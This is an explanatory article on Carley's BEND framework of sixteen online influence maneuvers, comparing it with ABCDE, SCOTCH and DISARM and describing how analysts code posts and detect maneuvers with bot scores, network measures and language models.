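# The BEND framework for describing online influence maneuvers

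## What BEND is for and how it compares with other frameworks

BEND is a set of sixteen named maneuvers for describing how people and automated accounts try to change what an online community talks about and who in it talks to whom. Kathleen Carley, a professor of societal computing at Carnegie Mellon University, developed it with colleagues. Analysts apply it to influence operations, which are organized efforts to change what a population believes, discusses or does. They want to know who did what to whom and with what effect, and they use the maneuvers to describe what was done.

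BEND belongs to a young field called social cybersecurity. Ordinary cybersecurity protects machines, while social cybersecurity concerns people who use technology to "hack" other people, as Beskow and Carley (2019) put it in *Social Cybersecurity*. Carley (2020), in *Social cybersecurity*, also distinguishes the field from cognitive security, which studies how a message exploits the limits of one person's thinking. Social cybersecurity studies that person together with the surrounding group.

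BEND focuses on the topic-oriented community, a set of accounts that more or less talk to each other about roughly the same thing. Nobody has to join it. Its members are loosely connected by following, mentioning, replying to and retweeting each other, and one account can belong to many communities. Carley gives plane spotters as an example of a vast community with few internal ties. The echo chamber is the opposite extreme, with dense ties, a narrow topic, and messages that reach everyone quickly.

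A bot is an account that uses software to automate all or most of its posting. Some bots are useful, such as those that warn of natural disasters. A troll is a person who posts to disrupt, often behind a false identity. A cyborg is a person assisted by a bot. The person writes the delicate replies, and the software handles the high-volume posting.

### From four Ds to sixteen maneuvers

In 2015 Ben Nimmo, later of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, described Russian propaganda with four verbs: dismiss, distort, distract and dismay. David Beskow, a US Army officer then writing his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, built on these with Carley. Their table of sixteen "forms of maneuver" appeared in the Army journal *Military Review* in spring 2019, and Carley restated it with small changes in a 2020 paper. The text of her paper replaces Nimmo's "dismiss" with "disrupt", but the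 tables in both papers list the BEND category as "dismiss".

One of Carley's two reasons for going beyond the Ds was that campaigns change networks as well as messages. She illustrates this with the Firibi gnome, a set of bots that infiltrated an online community of Syrian expatriates and sympathizers of the Islamic State group. The bots first mentioned one another, which led the platform's software to recommend their posts to people with similar interests. Then they followed and retweeted a prominent imam, who may not have known about it. This raised the imam's standing and carried the bots' posts to the imam's followers. The bots began only then to promote a website that collected money for the children of Syria. An analyst using the four Ds could have looked at the fundraising posts and missed how the bots had built an audience for them.

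Her other reason was that the Ds describe only destructive messages, while real campaigns also encourage, explain and please. In Ukraine, around the time of the 2013 protests, some young men who did not know each other were posting provocative pictures of women. Bots began mentioning several of the men in the same tweets and sending out more such pictures. The men discovered one another and formed a group, and the bots then occasionally added information about where to get guns and how to join the fighting. Carley labels the early steps build, enhance and excite, which are all "positive" maneuvers, and the later one distort. "Positive" means only that a maneuver builds up a topic, person or group or stirs good feeling, and does not imply approval.

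Carley goes further and argues that successful campaigns typically work on both the conversation and the community. Her evidence is three case studies from her own group's research, which are enough to show that the four Ds leave things out. But without failed campaigns for comparison, she cannot establish that working on both makes a campaign succeed.

BEND sorts maneuvers into a grid. One axis separates narrative maneuvers, which act on what people discuss, from network maneuvers, which act on who is connected to whom. The other separates positive maneuvers from negative ones. The initials of the four groups spell BEND.

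| | Narrative maneuvers | Network maneuvers |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | engage, explain, excite, enhance | back, build, bridge, boost |
| Negative | dismiss, distort, dismay, distract | neutralize, nuke, narrow, neglect |

### The full scheme

In the 2020 paper, the grid is one of BEND's four steps, but it is the best-known part, and many readers take it for the whole framework.

The analyst first identifies the actor. Carley's categories include bots, trolls, news agencies, government accounts and celebrities. Other categories describe an actor's influence, such as super-spreaders, which reach many accounts, and super-friends, which have many two-way ties. The analyst then identifies the target, which may be a topic-oriented community or a single account, and labels each message with the maneuvers it is consistent with. Finally, the analyst measures how the target's network and content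 have changed over time. In training slides, Carley (2021) defines a maneuver as an action by a sender to achieve a specific effect on a target, and lists polarization, hysteria and a drift toward an echo chamber among the possible impacts. According to the slides, a sender can also work through secondary actors, so the account that posts may not be the party behind the maneuver.

In the Ukrainian case, the actors were bots, whose controllers appeared to be working in Russia's interest. They targeted the young men with the build, enhance, excite and distort maneuvers. As a result, strangers began to follow each other and became a community. Carley doesn't report how many of them, if any, took up arms, so the case shows an effect on a network but leaves open whether there was an effect on the war.

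That fourth step is also the one analysts have most often left out. Hicks (2025), in *AI-Enabled Social Cyber Maneuver Detection and Creation*, a doctoral thesis from Carnegie Mellon, points out that BEND defines its maneuvers by their effects, whereas earlier detection methods mostly inferred what the sender was attempting. A reader of a BEND analysis therefore needs to check whether a label describes an effect or an attempt, because finding that bots built a community is very different from finding that they posted messages of the kind that might build one.

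### ABCDE, SCOTCH and DISARM

Several other frameworks cover related topics but are meant for different users. François (2019) wrote *Actors, Behaviors, Content* for regulators and technology companies. Her ABC framework separates manipulative actors, deceptive behavior and harmful content because each needs its own remedy. She illustrates this with Facebook's removal of 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines in March 2019. Facebook removed them because the people behind them coordinated through fake accounts, not because of what they posted.

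Brookings' *Adding a D to the ABC disinformation framework* proposed a fourth letter. *The EU's Role in Fighting Disinformation* (Pamment, 2020), which the EU's diplomatic service commissioned, then set out five: actor, behavior, content, degree and effect. Each letter has a list of questions, such as whether the actor is an agent of a foreign government, whether there is evidence of coordination behind the scenes, or whether the content dissuades people from voting. The answers help an official decide whether a case is misinformation, disinformation, an influence operation or foreign interference, and then which institution should deal with it. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, puts similar questions to humanitarian workers in its toolkit on information risks.

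ABCDE and BEND both end with an effect, but the term means different things in each. In Pamment's ABCDE it is a judgment of how much a case threatens health, elections or security, which the analyst can base on the other four components, while in Carley's BEND it is a measured change in a particular community. The frameworks also differ on intent, since ABCDE includes direct questions about deception and malice and BEND has none. A health ministry that cheers people up about vaccination is using excite just as a propagandist might, so a BEND label alone is not evidence of wrongdoing.

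SCOTCH stands for source, channel, objective, target, composition and hook, where composition means the content and the hook is the technical or psychological device that captures attention. The Atlantic Council's *SCOTCH* (2021) presents it as a tool for briefing decision makers quickly, and its model entry summarizes an invented campaign against the 2020 US election in one 44-word sentence. The same publication criticizes BEND and the four Ds as incomplete because they cover only the means of manipulation and some tactical objectives. This criticism is fair if BEND is taken as only its sixteen words. It is less fair to the 2020 scheme, which also includes actor, target and impact, though not the platform or the campaign's ultimate aim.

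DISARM is by far the most detailed of the group. It grew out of AMITT, a catalog of misinformation tactics that a volunteer working group modeled on security teams' catalogs of hackers' methods. Venhaus, Fulk and colleagues (2021), from the research organization MITRE and Florida International University, extended AMITT, and the two versions merged into DISARM in 2022. DISARM divides an operation into four phases (plan, prepare, execute, assess), sixteen tactics and more than a hundred techniques. For example, "Deliver content" is a tactic in the execute phase, and its techniques include placing advertisements, replying to posts and attracting traditional media. The DISARM Foundation, which maintains the framework, leaves users to decide what is true and codes only behavior. Planning and preparation count as behavior, so a full DISARM entry covers events before the first post, and social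 media data alone may hold little evidence of them.

The Ukrainian case makes the differences easier to see. The entries below are illustrations, not published codings.

| Framework | What an analyst might record | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| BEND | Build, enhance and excite toward scattered young men, then distort; the men begin to follow each other | To learn how someone is changing a community or its conversation, for good or ill |
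| ABCDE | Apparently pro-Russian operators; covert automation; provocative images and calls to fight; a narrow male audience; a threat to public safety | To decide how serious a case is and which institution should respond |
| SCOTCH | Apparently pro-Russian actors used Twitter bots to draw young men in Ukraine into the fighting, with provocative images as content and group mentions as the hook | To brief a decision maker on a whole campaign |
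| DISARM | Tactics such as "establish social assets", "microtarget" and "drive offline activity", each with its techniques | To share and count cases across organizations, or match them to countermeasures |

Hicks, whose thesis committee included Carley as chair and Beskow as a member, makes the fullest case for BEND against these rivals. Hicks argues that leaders need a short vocabulary for saying what they want done or what an adversary is doing, without spelling out how. Hicks objects that ABCDE takes five paragraphs to fill in and that SCOTCH amounts to a full operations order, while BEND conveys the same point in a word. BEND also covers networks and benign messages, which the four Ds do not. The Atlantic Council considers brevity SCOTCH's chief virtue, but this is compatible with Hicks's complaint because a SCOTCH sentence is short for a description of a whole campaign, whereas a BEND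 word names only one act.

Pastor-Galindo, Nespoli and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Operations in Social Networks*, instead favor the line of frameworks from AMITT to DISARM. They credit BEND with detailing narrative and structural maneuvers but describe the DISARM line as "more rigorous". They value a fixed hierarchy of codes that many organizations can share, attach evidence to and link with prepared responses. Their own study illustrates the benefit of shared codes. Because analysts at another institute had already tagged 81 foreign campaigns against elections and referendums with DISARM techniques, Pastor-Galindo and colleagues could sort 80 of them into seven broader strategies and find that 74 combined more than one.

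Neither verdict rests on a trial in which analysts applied both frameworks to the same campaign. "More rigorous" is best read as a description of how finely and systematically DISARM divides its subject, not as evidence that two analysts would agree more often on a DISARM technique than on a BEND maneuver. DISARM is also weaker at assessing effects on communities, where BEND is most ambitious. Its assess phase covers the operators' review of their own results, so an outside analyst needs another method to find out whether a community split or grew.

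Analysts can use more than one framework. The Atlantic Council suggests BEND for describing the hooks of a campaign, and Hicks proposes using the maneuvers as shorthand inside SCOTCH or under the "effect" of ABCDE. Using them under "effect" works only if the analyst has measured a change. A label based on a message's wording describes behavior or content, so it belongs under B or C.

### Who uses BEND

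Carley's group at Carnegie Mellon remains the center of BEND research, and the US Navy has been its most visible sponsor. In a 2020 article in the Office of Naval Research's *Future Force*, Carley presented BEND as a playbook for measuring communication, including the Navy's own. She reported that analysts had used its measures on data from two NATO exercises, Baltic Operations and Trident Juncture. Another article in the same issue describes analysts at Baltic Operations 2019 using a different tool to look for distort, dismiss, dismay and distract tactics, so the older four Ds were still in use alongside BEND.

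According to a 2024 summary from Navy SBIR, the Navy's small-business research program, the Navy invested about $1.24 million in BEND software, with another $1.35 million in follow-on funding. The money went to Carley's company. The summary also lists the exercise DEFENDER-Europe 21 and two contracts for the Naval Air Warfare Center's training division among the uses. It is good evidence that the Navy bought and used the software, but weak evidence of how well the software worked, because it is a success story written to promote the program.

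BEND has gone furthest into military practice through training. Project OMEN, another Office of Naval Research effort, puts analysts and planners through invented social media crises. *Maneuvering in the Social Media Space* (Borders, Ross and Williams, 2023) describes a demonstration in which twelve participants worked through one such scenario over three days. The researchers drew on a BEND playbook and other sources to develop a 59-item scale for rating the participants' performance. They were testing the scale, so their results do not show whether knowing BEND made anyone a better analyst. BEND is further from adoption in formal doctrine. Hicks lists a dozen US military manuals and instructions that touch on the information environment, and designs planning products as a proposal for fitting BEND into them.

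Signs of recent uptake are mixed. In *The Architects of Narrative Evolution* (2026), Ng, Zeng and Ponmani, one Carnegie Mellon researcher and two members of Singapore's Ministry of Defence, build partly on BEND to trace how a narrative moves from its first appearance online to protest or war. They find BEND too narrow for this because it covers only the digital realm and single actions by single actors. The first criticism is sound. The second applies more to the practice of labeling messages one at a time than to Carley's definition, which covers sets of maneuvers by one or more actors.

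European institutions have mostly chosen DISARM over BEND. Pastor-Galindo and colleagues count the EU's diplomatic service and its cybersecurity agency among DISARM's adopters. The NATO StratCom COE's *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (January 2026) also applied DISARM to analyze behavior in its case studies.

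## Assigning the sixteen maneuvers

Two sets of BEND definitions are in use, and an analyst has to choose one before labeling anything. The older set is the table in Carley's 2020 paper. Janice Blane, one of Carley's co-authors, revised the scheme in a 2023 doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon, and Hicks restated the revised definitions in 2025. *Social-Cyber Maneuvers During the COVID-19 Vaccine Initial Rollout* (Blane, Bellutta and Carley, March 2022) still used the old names.

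Each set has sixteen maneuvers, but the table below has seventeen rows because negate is only in the revised set and nuke is only in the older one. The examples are invented and involve a resident named Maria Ortiz, who is campaigning against her town's plan to close its library. All but the nuke example follow the revised definitions. Each positive maneuver comes just before its opposite in the revised set.

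| Maneuver | 2020 definition | Revised definition | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engage | Bring up a related, relevant topic | Make the topic matter more to readers, often with an anecdote or a way to take part | "My son learned to read there. The council votes Tuesday, and anyone can speak." |
| Dismiss | Say why the topic is unimportant | Make the topic matter less to readers, often by suggesting they cannot affect it or be affected by it | "Nobody here uses the library. You won't notice when it's gone." |
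| Explain | Give details on the topic or elaborate on it | Clarify the topic, often with details | "Closing it saves $200,000, which is 0.4 percent of the budget." |
| Distort | Alter the topic's main message | Obscure the topic, often by supporting one point of view or questioning details | "It's not a closure, it's an upgrade to online lending. And who made up that budget figure?" |
| Excite | Elicit a positive emotion | Make readers feel a positive emotion through discussion of a topic or community | "What a turnout today! So proud of this town!" |
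| Dismay | Elicit a negative emotion | Make readers feel a negative emotion in the same way | "Old people will sit alone all winter." |
| Enhance | Encourage the group to continue with the topic | Widen the topic's scope, often by making it the master topic that others link to | "If the library closes, the job center upstairs closes too." |
| Distract | Discuss a totally different, irrelevant topic | Redirect readers to another topic, often by making the original one of many | "Enough about books. Who paid for the mayor's boat?" |
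| Back | Raise an opinion leader's importance or create a new leader | Raise an actor's real or apparent importance or effectiveness | "Follow Maria Ortiz. She has read the whole budget." |
| Negate | Not in the set | Lower an actor's real or apparent importance or effectiveness | "Ortiz doesn't even live here. Stop sharing her posts." |
| Build | Create a group or the appearance of one | Create a group, or the appearance of one, where there was none | A post tags eight parents who have complained separately and suggests that they talk. |
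| Narrow | Cut a group off from others or marginalize it | Make a group more specialized, or seem so, possibly until it splits | "Parents and pensioners want different things. Parents need their own group." |
| Bridge | Connect two or more groups | Connect two or more groups, or seem to | A post tags the library group and a group defending the swimming pool: "Same cuts, same fight." |
| Neutralize | Lower an opinion leader's importance | Make a group irrelevant, or seem so, or dismantle it | "This campaign has no purpose now. Time to shut the group down." |
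| Boost | Make a group larger, or seem larger | Make a group larger or better connected, or seem so | "Everyone add two neighbors to the group tonight." |
| Neglect | Make a group smaller, or seem smaller | Make a group smaller or less connected, or seem so | "Half the members have left already. You may as well go." |
| Nuke | Dismantle or break up a group, or seem to | Dropped | The platform bans the campaign's group. |

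### What the revision changed

The most confusing change concerns attacks on leaders. In the older set these are called neutralize, and Beskow and Carley gave the example of reducing the number of people who can follow, reply to or pay attention to a leader. In the revised set they are called negate, which can target any actor, not only an opinion leader. Neutralize now covers both making a group irrelevant and dismantling it, which made nuke redundant.

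"Narrow" used to mean isolating a group from other groups, but it now means making the group more specialized, sometimes until it splits. The revised set therefore has no exact term for cutting the ties between two groups. An analyst who finds this happening should describe it in plain language and add "neutralize" only if the group also loses its relevance.

These changes altered which network maneuvers were paired as opposites. The training slides *BEND and Information Maneuvers* (Carley, 2021) show the older pairs side by side.

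| Positive maneuver | Older opposite | Revised opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Back | Neutralize | Negate |
| Build | Nuke | Narrow |
| Bridge | Narrow | Neutralize |
| Boost | Neglect | Neglect |

The older pairs were more symmetrical than the revised ones, since nuking a group undoes building it and isolating a group undoes bridging it. Hicks proposes identifying neutralize by looking for a group whose members have more connections to other groups than to one another, a pattern that extensive bridging could also produce. The pairs help analysts remember the categories, but one maneuver in a pair doesn't necessarily cancel the other.

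The narrative pairs stayed the same: engage and dismiss, explain and distort, excite and dismay, enhance and distract. However, the definitions of engage and enhance nearly swapped. Engage used to mean raising a related topic, which is now close to enhance. Enhance used to mean encouraging a group to continue with its topic, and much of that now falls under engage. Carley's 2021 slides were already inconsistent about enhance before the revision. One defines it as encouraging the group to continue. Another pairs it with dismiss and defines it as saying why the topic is important and adding information, which overlaps with explain.

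The revision also made smaller changes that affect borderline cases. The definitions of all eight network maneuvers now cover apparent changes as well as real ones, while in the 2020 table only those of build, boost, nuke and neglect did. Boost and neglect now cover the connections among a group's members as well as its size.

Even recent work doesn't always distinguish the categories clearly. *Extending the BEND Framework to Webgraphs* (Carragher, Herdrich and colleagues, 2025) uses the revised names but defines both neutralize and narrow as making a group irrelevant or seemingly so. Its formula for narrow measures how concentrated a website's incoming links are among a few sources, which is closer to specialization, so readers need to check the formula as well as the maneuver's name.

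### Coding steps

The analyst first writes down the topic and the target, because the same words can be on topic in one community and off topic in another. Recording the target also keeps labels from seeming to contradict each other. In the 2021 slides, Carley labels one storyline from China-sponsored Twitter accounts, about supporting the police to protect Hong Kong, as back, enhance, neutralize and dismay. Back and neutralize were opposites in the framework at the time, but the combination makes sense if the accounts were backing the police and neutralizing the protesters' leaders. Writing "back (police)" is clearer than writing "back" alone.

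The next step is to decide whether the post acts on what people are discussing, on who is connected to whom, or on both. Hicks's rule of thumb is that a message's wording matters more for narrative maneuvers, while mentions, reposts and other data around the text matter more for network maneuvers. This does not always hold. Engage is a narrative maneuver, but in Hicks's software for generating practice posts, choosing it makes a post more likely to be a repost, reply or quote, as does choosing back or neutralize.

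The analyst then chooses the direction by asking whether the post builds up or weakens the target. Tone can mislead. Only excite and dismay have emotion in their definitions, although Carragher and colleagues describe all the narrative maneuvers as evoking positive or negative emotions. A gloomy post full of budget figures can be explain, even though explain is a positive maneuver. A BEND label also doesn't establish whether a post is true. A detailed falsehood can look very much like explain, so the analyst has to check facts separately before deciding whether a post clarifies a topic or obscures it.

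Most posts worth coding will need more than one label. Carley gives the example of a *Russian Insider* headline that called Israel's Iron Dome air defense a failure and said that Russian systems worked. She labels it enhance, explain and dismay, which mixes two positive maneuvers with a negative one. Hicks's generator similarly picks a first maneuver for a post and then may add others, according to how often they occur together. Each label should still have its own evidence, such as a phrase or a mention, because otherwise an analyst could attach many of the maneuvers to almost any angry post.

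Finally, the analyst records which definitions they used and whether each label describes an attempt or a measured effect. The maneuver names alone may not identify the version. For example, Hicks's 2024 thesis proposal uses the revised definition of neutralize, but its simulation tables list "Null" instead.

### The Ukrainian young men

In the Ukrainian case, Carley (2020) labels mentioning the young men together as "build," rebroadcasting some images and pointing to others as "enhance," the new positive language as "excite," and the later posts about the revolution as "distort."

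*Build* and *excite* still apply after the revision. *Enhance* fits less well, because rebroadcasting pictures encourages a group to continue but doesn't widen its topic. *Back* would fit better if the reposts raised one man's standing. The choice of maneuver also depends on timing, because the first mentions helped to create a group, but later ones would strengthen the ties within it, which is *boost*.

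The last step shows why the topic has to be chosen first. If the topic is the pictures, posts about guns are off topic, and distract fits at least as well as Carley's distort. If the topic is the war, information about how to join the fighting offers readers a way to take part, so in the revised set it counts as engage. Both codings are defensible, although one is negative and the other positive.

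### The Firibi gnome bots

Carley labeled the Firibi gnome case at least three times. She used the same labels in her 2019 slides, *Social Cyber-Security Dynamics*, and her 2021 slides, but different ones in the 2020 paper. The last column below applies the revised definitions and is not a published coding.

| What the bots did | 2020 paper | 2019 and 2021 slides | Revised definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
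| Mentioned one another | Build | Build | Build |
| Followed a prominent imam, and retweeted him according to the paper | Boost | Back | Back (imam) |
| Became connected to the imam's community | Engage | Bridge | Bridge |
| Posted about the needs of Syrian children | No label | Dismay | Dismay |
| Sent people to a charity website | Enhance | Back | Engage, or back (charity) |

In the paper, Carley writes that the bots "boosted" the imam's social influence. But in her own table, "boost" means making a group larger and "back" means raising a leader's importance, so "back" is the correct label for the bots' effect on the imam. By attaching themselves to him, the bots also made the surrounding community larger, or at least made it look larger, so the same act can back a person and boost a group.

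"Engaged" has a similar problem. Carley uses it in its everyday sense for the bots' entry into the community, but her table defines engage as bringing up a related topic. Later in the paper, she adds that messages in Syria served to explain, though her account of the case does not use that label. Many BEND names are ordinary English verbs, so it is easy to slip from the technical meaning to the familiar one.

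The charity website is harder to classify because there are better reasons to disagree about the label. A post that sends people to the site keeps a conversation about Syria going, which fits the old definition of "enhance". It also raises the charity's profile, which fits "back", and gives readers something to do, which fits the revised definition of "engage". Choosing "back" also requires the analyst to treat a website, or the organization behind it, as an actor.

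Similar behavior can lead to opposite labels. The 2019 slides describe an intimidation campaign against Iona Craig, an Irish freelance journalist reporting on Yemen. Many random accounts followed her every day, some with disturbing profile pictures, and by June 2018 about 18,800 of her followers had bot-like screen names. Carley labels this "nuke," although that maneuver was defined for groups and Craig is one person. "Neutralize" would have fit better at the time, and "negate" fits better now. In the Firibi case, a rush of bot followers was labeled "back." An analyst who knows only that bots followed an account can't tell which of the two maneuvers occurred without evidence of how the followers behaved or what happened to the account afterward.

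If BEND's own developer labels a case in more than one way, other analysts are likely to differ as well. They can resolve disagreements more easily when they record a target and a reason for each label.

### One post under both sets

The post in the table, "If the library closes, the job center upstairs closes too," is engage under the 2020 definitions because it raises a related and relevant topic. It is enhance under the revised definitions because it broadens the topic of the closure. A post such as "Keep telling your stories, the council is listening" changes from enhance to engage.

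Suppose a campaign produces sixty posts like the first and forty like the second. A researcher using the 2020 definitions would label sixty posts as engage and forty as enhance, while one using the revised definitions would label forty as engage and sixty as enhance. Anyone comparing their reports might conclude that the campaign had changed its approach, even though both researchers classified the same posts.

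Misreading neutralize can be more serious. A high count in an older study suggests attacks on leaders, but in a newer one it suggests attempts to make groups irrelevant or break them up. These would call for different responses, since protecting a few prominent accounts does little for a community that is breaking up.

Some old results convert fairly well. The old neutralize corresponds roughly to negate, and the old nuke falls within the new neutralize. Engage, enhance and narrow cannot be converted this way, so a researcher has to relabel the original messages. If the messages are no longer available, broader categories are safer, because every change of meaning stayed within one of BEND's four groups. For example, the total number of positive narrative maneuvers can still be compared, even though counts of engage and enhance cannot. Blane and colleagues also sorted the maneuvers into six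 broader categories. One of these, developing the narrative, contains engage, explain and enhance, so its total is unaffected by meanings that moved between them. Their category for affecting leaders contains back and neutralize, but negate would have to replace neutralize for use with newer data.

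## Detecting maneuvers in social media and web data

Studies using BEND can cover more than a million posts, too many to code by hand. Analysts usually use two programs from Netanomics, a division of Carley's company. NetMapper analyzes text, and ORA-PRO analyzes networks. Together they support cue-based detection, which means inferring an attempted maneuver from a message's wording and its sender's place in the network. Blane and colleagues describe the process step by step in their study of COVID-19 vaccine tweets.

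### From posts to a BEND report

Blane and colleagues first collected tweets through Twitter's application programming interface (API), which lets software request data. They searched for pandemic terms, kept the tweets that also contained a vaccine term, and removed those from non-English-speaking users. This left about 3.8 million tweets from three short periods between December 2020 and January 2021. The search terms included slogans from both sides of the vaccine debate, such as "thisisourshot" and "mybodymychoice". A community that uses none of the search terms will be missing from every later step.

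Collection became much harder after Twitter, now X, ended free access to its API in 2023. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025), a paper on researchers' access to data under the EU's Digital Services Act, reports that earlier studies of bots relied on tweets, account details, retweet networks, posting times, locations and lists of accounts linked to state operations. An analyst who can get only the text of posts can still count emotional words, but has little evidence for network maneuvers. Uneven collection also distorts comparisons over time, since a group may seem to shrink when the analyst has captured less of it. The four datasets in Hicks's 2025 thesis all date from 2020 to 2022, before free access ended.

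The second step is to score the accounts. BotHunter, which Beskow and Carley developed, estimates the probability that an account is a bot. It is a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees, and they trained it on labeled Twitter data. Its features include follower counts, account age, the length of the screen name, and the timing and content of posts. Blane and colleagues counted an account as a bot only if it scored at least 75 percent, accepting that they would miss some bots in order to mislabel fewer people. The score helps identify the actor but doesn't show which maneuver the account is carrying out.

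Bot scores can change as more posts come in. In a Carnegie Mellon thesis, *The Foundations of Cyber Social Agents*, Ng (2026) tracked how often accounts' labels flipped between "bot" and "not bot" and concluded that 20 tweets or ten days of tweets are enough for a reasonably stable answer. The vaccine data contain only about two tweets per user. BotHunter also uses profile details, which do not depend on the number of posts, but scores for accounts that appear once or twice still deserve caution.

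NetMapper then extracts linguistic cues from each post, such as the number of positive and negative terms, the types of pronouns and the emojis. These cues are meant to capture the message's sentiment and its author's emotional state. NetMapper relies partly on dictionaries, and counting words is a poor way to detect irony. In the invented library dispute, "Great, another brilliant idea from the council" contains two positive words but probably wouldn't excite anyone.

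Next, the analyst sorts accounts by stance, because the same post can back one side's leader and attack the other's. ORA-PRO's stance detector starts with a few hashtags the analyst has labeled by hand, which for the library might be #SaveOurLibrary and #BalanceTheBudget. The software assigns a stance to accounts that used these hashtags, then to other hashtags that one side uses overwhelmingly, then to the accounts that used those. It also labels accounts connected mostly to one side, and repeats the process to label more accounts and hashtags.

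This saves a lot of reading, but it can also spread mistakes, for example when people use an opponent's hashtag to mock it. The software gives each label a confidence score. In the vaccine study, the average score was 99 to 100 percent for pro-vaccine users in every period. For anti-vaccine users, it was about 85 percent before and during the rollout and 67 percent six weeks later. These scores are the algorithm's estimates, so they don't show how many labels a human reader would have confirmed.

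Finally, ORA-PRO combines the cues with information about the sender's network and produces a BEND report, which lists the maneuvers associated with each message and account. Carley's 2021 training slides show the maneuvers alongside other results, such as which groups and users key accounts were trying to reach and how inward-looking each community was. She describes BEND, with suitable caution, as showing whether a message is "potentially altering" a community or a narrative. Blane and colleagues combined the report with manual labeling of the 100 most widely spread tweets from each side in each period, so their results reflect human judgment as well as software.

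The current version of cue-based detection is CUE+. According to Hicks, it developed through three studies between 2020 and 2022 and took its present form in Blane's 2023 thesis. It uses a more complex system of weights than earlier versions to decide which maneuvers a message's cues indicate. The cues and the original BEND metrics are proprietary, so an outsider who disagrees with a label cannot recalculate it. CUE+ still starts from a message and its sender, and it still detects attempted maneuvers, not whether they succeed.

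### Measuring effects on the target

Hicks objects to cue-based detection because BEND defines maneuvers by their effects. The definition of boost, for example, doesn't specify any words a message must contain. Hicks compares cue-based detection to predicting what a bomber will destroy by looking at the plane and its payload, and proposes inspecting the city afterward instead.

Effects-based detection starts by finding groups of accounts that both interact with each other and discuss the same concepts. The analyst matches each group in one period with its counterpart in the next and measures what has changed. The change counts as evidence of a maneuver only if it exceeds the change in the whole dataset, which serves as the baseline. Hicks drafted a test for every maneuver, including these five:

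| Maneuver | Change in the target, beyond the baseline |
|---|---|
| Back | The account gains centrality, meaning that it becomes better connected in the network of interactions |
| Boost | The group gains members or density, the share of possible ties that actually exist |
| Bridge | Accounts on the edges of two groups gain centrality and betweenness, a measure of how often an account lies on the shortest path between others |
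| Excite | The target's own messages express more happiness and surprise |
| Dismiss | The topic takes up a smaller share of the target group's discussion |

Suppose posts about the library fall from 40 percent of a parents' group's posts in March to 25 percent in April, while their share of the whole dataset falls from 40 to 35 percent. The group's share has fallen 15 points, compared with a baseline of 5, which meets the test for dismiss. But posts about the mayor's boat could have caused the same drop, which would make the maneuver distract. The parents may also have lost interest because the school holidays began, with no maneuver involved.

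The baseline removes the effects of news that reaches everyone, but it would also hide a campaign that changed the whole conversation. The test for excite also misses everyone who reads without posting, because it measures what readers write, while the revised definition concerns what they feel.

Hicks acknowledges that analysts currently can't tie an observed effect to a single message, but at most to a broader campaign. In a 2024 thesis proposal, Hicks planned to count the maneuvers CUE+ found aimed at a group and compare that count with the effects measured in the group. This would require knowing how long a maneuver usually takes to have an effect, which a colleague, Jacob Shaha, was studying separately. The posted thesis includes charts of results, but the methods and results sections of that chapter are blank, and no later paper seems to have filled them in. The tests are a reasonable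 proposal, but their error rates are still unknown.

Another study from Carley's group gives a reason not to use attempted maneuvers as a proxy for their effects. In *Expanding the BEND Framework*, Marigliano, Shaha and Carley (2024) used ORA to label tweets by influential accounts discussing the war in Ukraine and COVID-19 lockdowns. They then tried to predict from the sixteen labels how each sender's position in the network would change. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The best R² for any measure of position was 0.08, and the average for every measure was below zero. An earlier study by the same team had reported values above 0.95.

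Marigliano and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people in the two debates used maneuvers too differently for one model to cover both. The design may also have contributed. Most of the changes around a tweet were close to zero, which left little to predict, and the model tracked the sender's position even though maneuvers such as negate target someone else. Given these other explanations, the failure doesn't prove that the labels were wrong, but it does make a count of boost messages poor evidence that a group grew.

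### Language models as labelers

Unlike word counts, language models can take context into account, so they are an obvious candidate for labeling maneuvers. Burghardt, Chen and Lerman (2024), in *Large Language Models Reveal Information Operation Goals, Tactics, and Narrative Frames*, tried this with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. They gave it the 2020 definitions of the eight narrative maneuvers and no worked examples. They left out the network maneuvers because posts alone are not enough to detect them.

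One test applied GPT-3.5 to posts from a pro-Ukraine campaign around the 2022 French presidential election. The model did well on "explain", picking out posts that gave specific examples of destruction in Ukraine. It did badly on "excite", which requires a positive emotion, choosing an agitated post in capital letters about Russia firing on a nuclear power plant. It also labeled posts about Ukraine's candidacy for the EU as "distract", on the grounds that they drew attention away from the war.

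The second mistake is one that a human coder could also make without a written topic. If the topic is Ukraine's relations with Europe, EU candidacy is central to it. Burghardt and colleagues suggest that the model may have needed ordinary posts for comparison. They checked the model's answers to other questions, such as which country a campaign targeted, against descriptions of 126 known operations. For BEND, they discuss only examples and report no accuracy rate for any maneuver.

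There appears to be no published test of a newer language model on BEND from 2025 or 2026. In the closest study, *Cognitive Threat Detection for SOC Operations*, Madhavan, Antonie and Scott (2026) had six models sort 900 election-related texts into six manipulation tactics, including conspiracy, discrediting and emotional manipulation. The system as a whole reached 54 percent accuracy. The best model varied by tactic, with Llama-3 70B leading on conspiracy and GPT-3.5 on emotional manipulation. But GPT-4 had produced the reference labels, so the scores measure agreement with GPT-4 more than correctness. All of these models are also well behind those available in late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of how a current model would do.

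Hicks's software for generating practice posts could be used to test any maneuver detector. It uses a language model to write posts that carry out chosen maneuvers, so the intended label of each post is known in advance. Hicks planned to check whether those maneuvers could be found in the output. The generated posts would be an easier test than real posts, which are not written to fit the definitions.

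### Websites and links

Influence operations also use websites. Search engines rank a site partly by the links it receives, so an operator can make a site more visible by getting other sites to link to it. Carragher and colleagues adapted BEND to webgraphs, networks whose nodes are websites and whose edges are the links between them. (The published version of their paper lists Evan Williams first, so other work may cite it as Williams and colleagues.) Unlike the original software, their method is a set of open formulas, one for each of the eight network maneuvers.

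The analyst chooses a set of target sites and divides it into groups. These are the formulas for four of the maneuvers:

| Maneuver | Score for one site |
|---|---|
| Back | Links from the site to others in its group ÷ (1 + links from the site to all other target sites) |
| Bridge | Links from the site to target sites in other groups ÷ (1 + links from the site to all other target sites) |
| Boost | Links to the site from sources that also link to another member of its group ÷ (1 + all links to the site) |
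| Negate | 1 − (average authority rating of the sources, weighted by their number of links ÷ 100) |

The authority ratings run from 0 to 100 and come from Ahrefs, a company that sells search-optimization tools.

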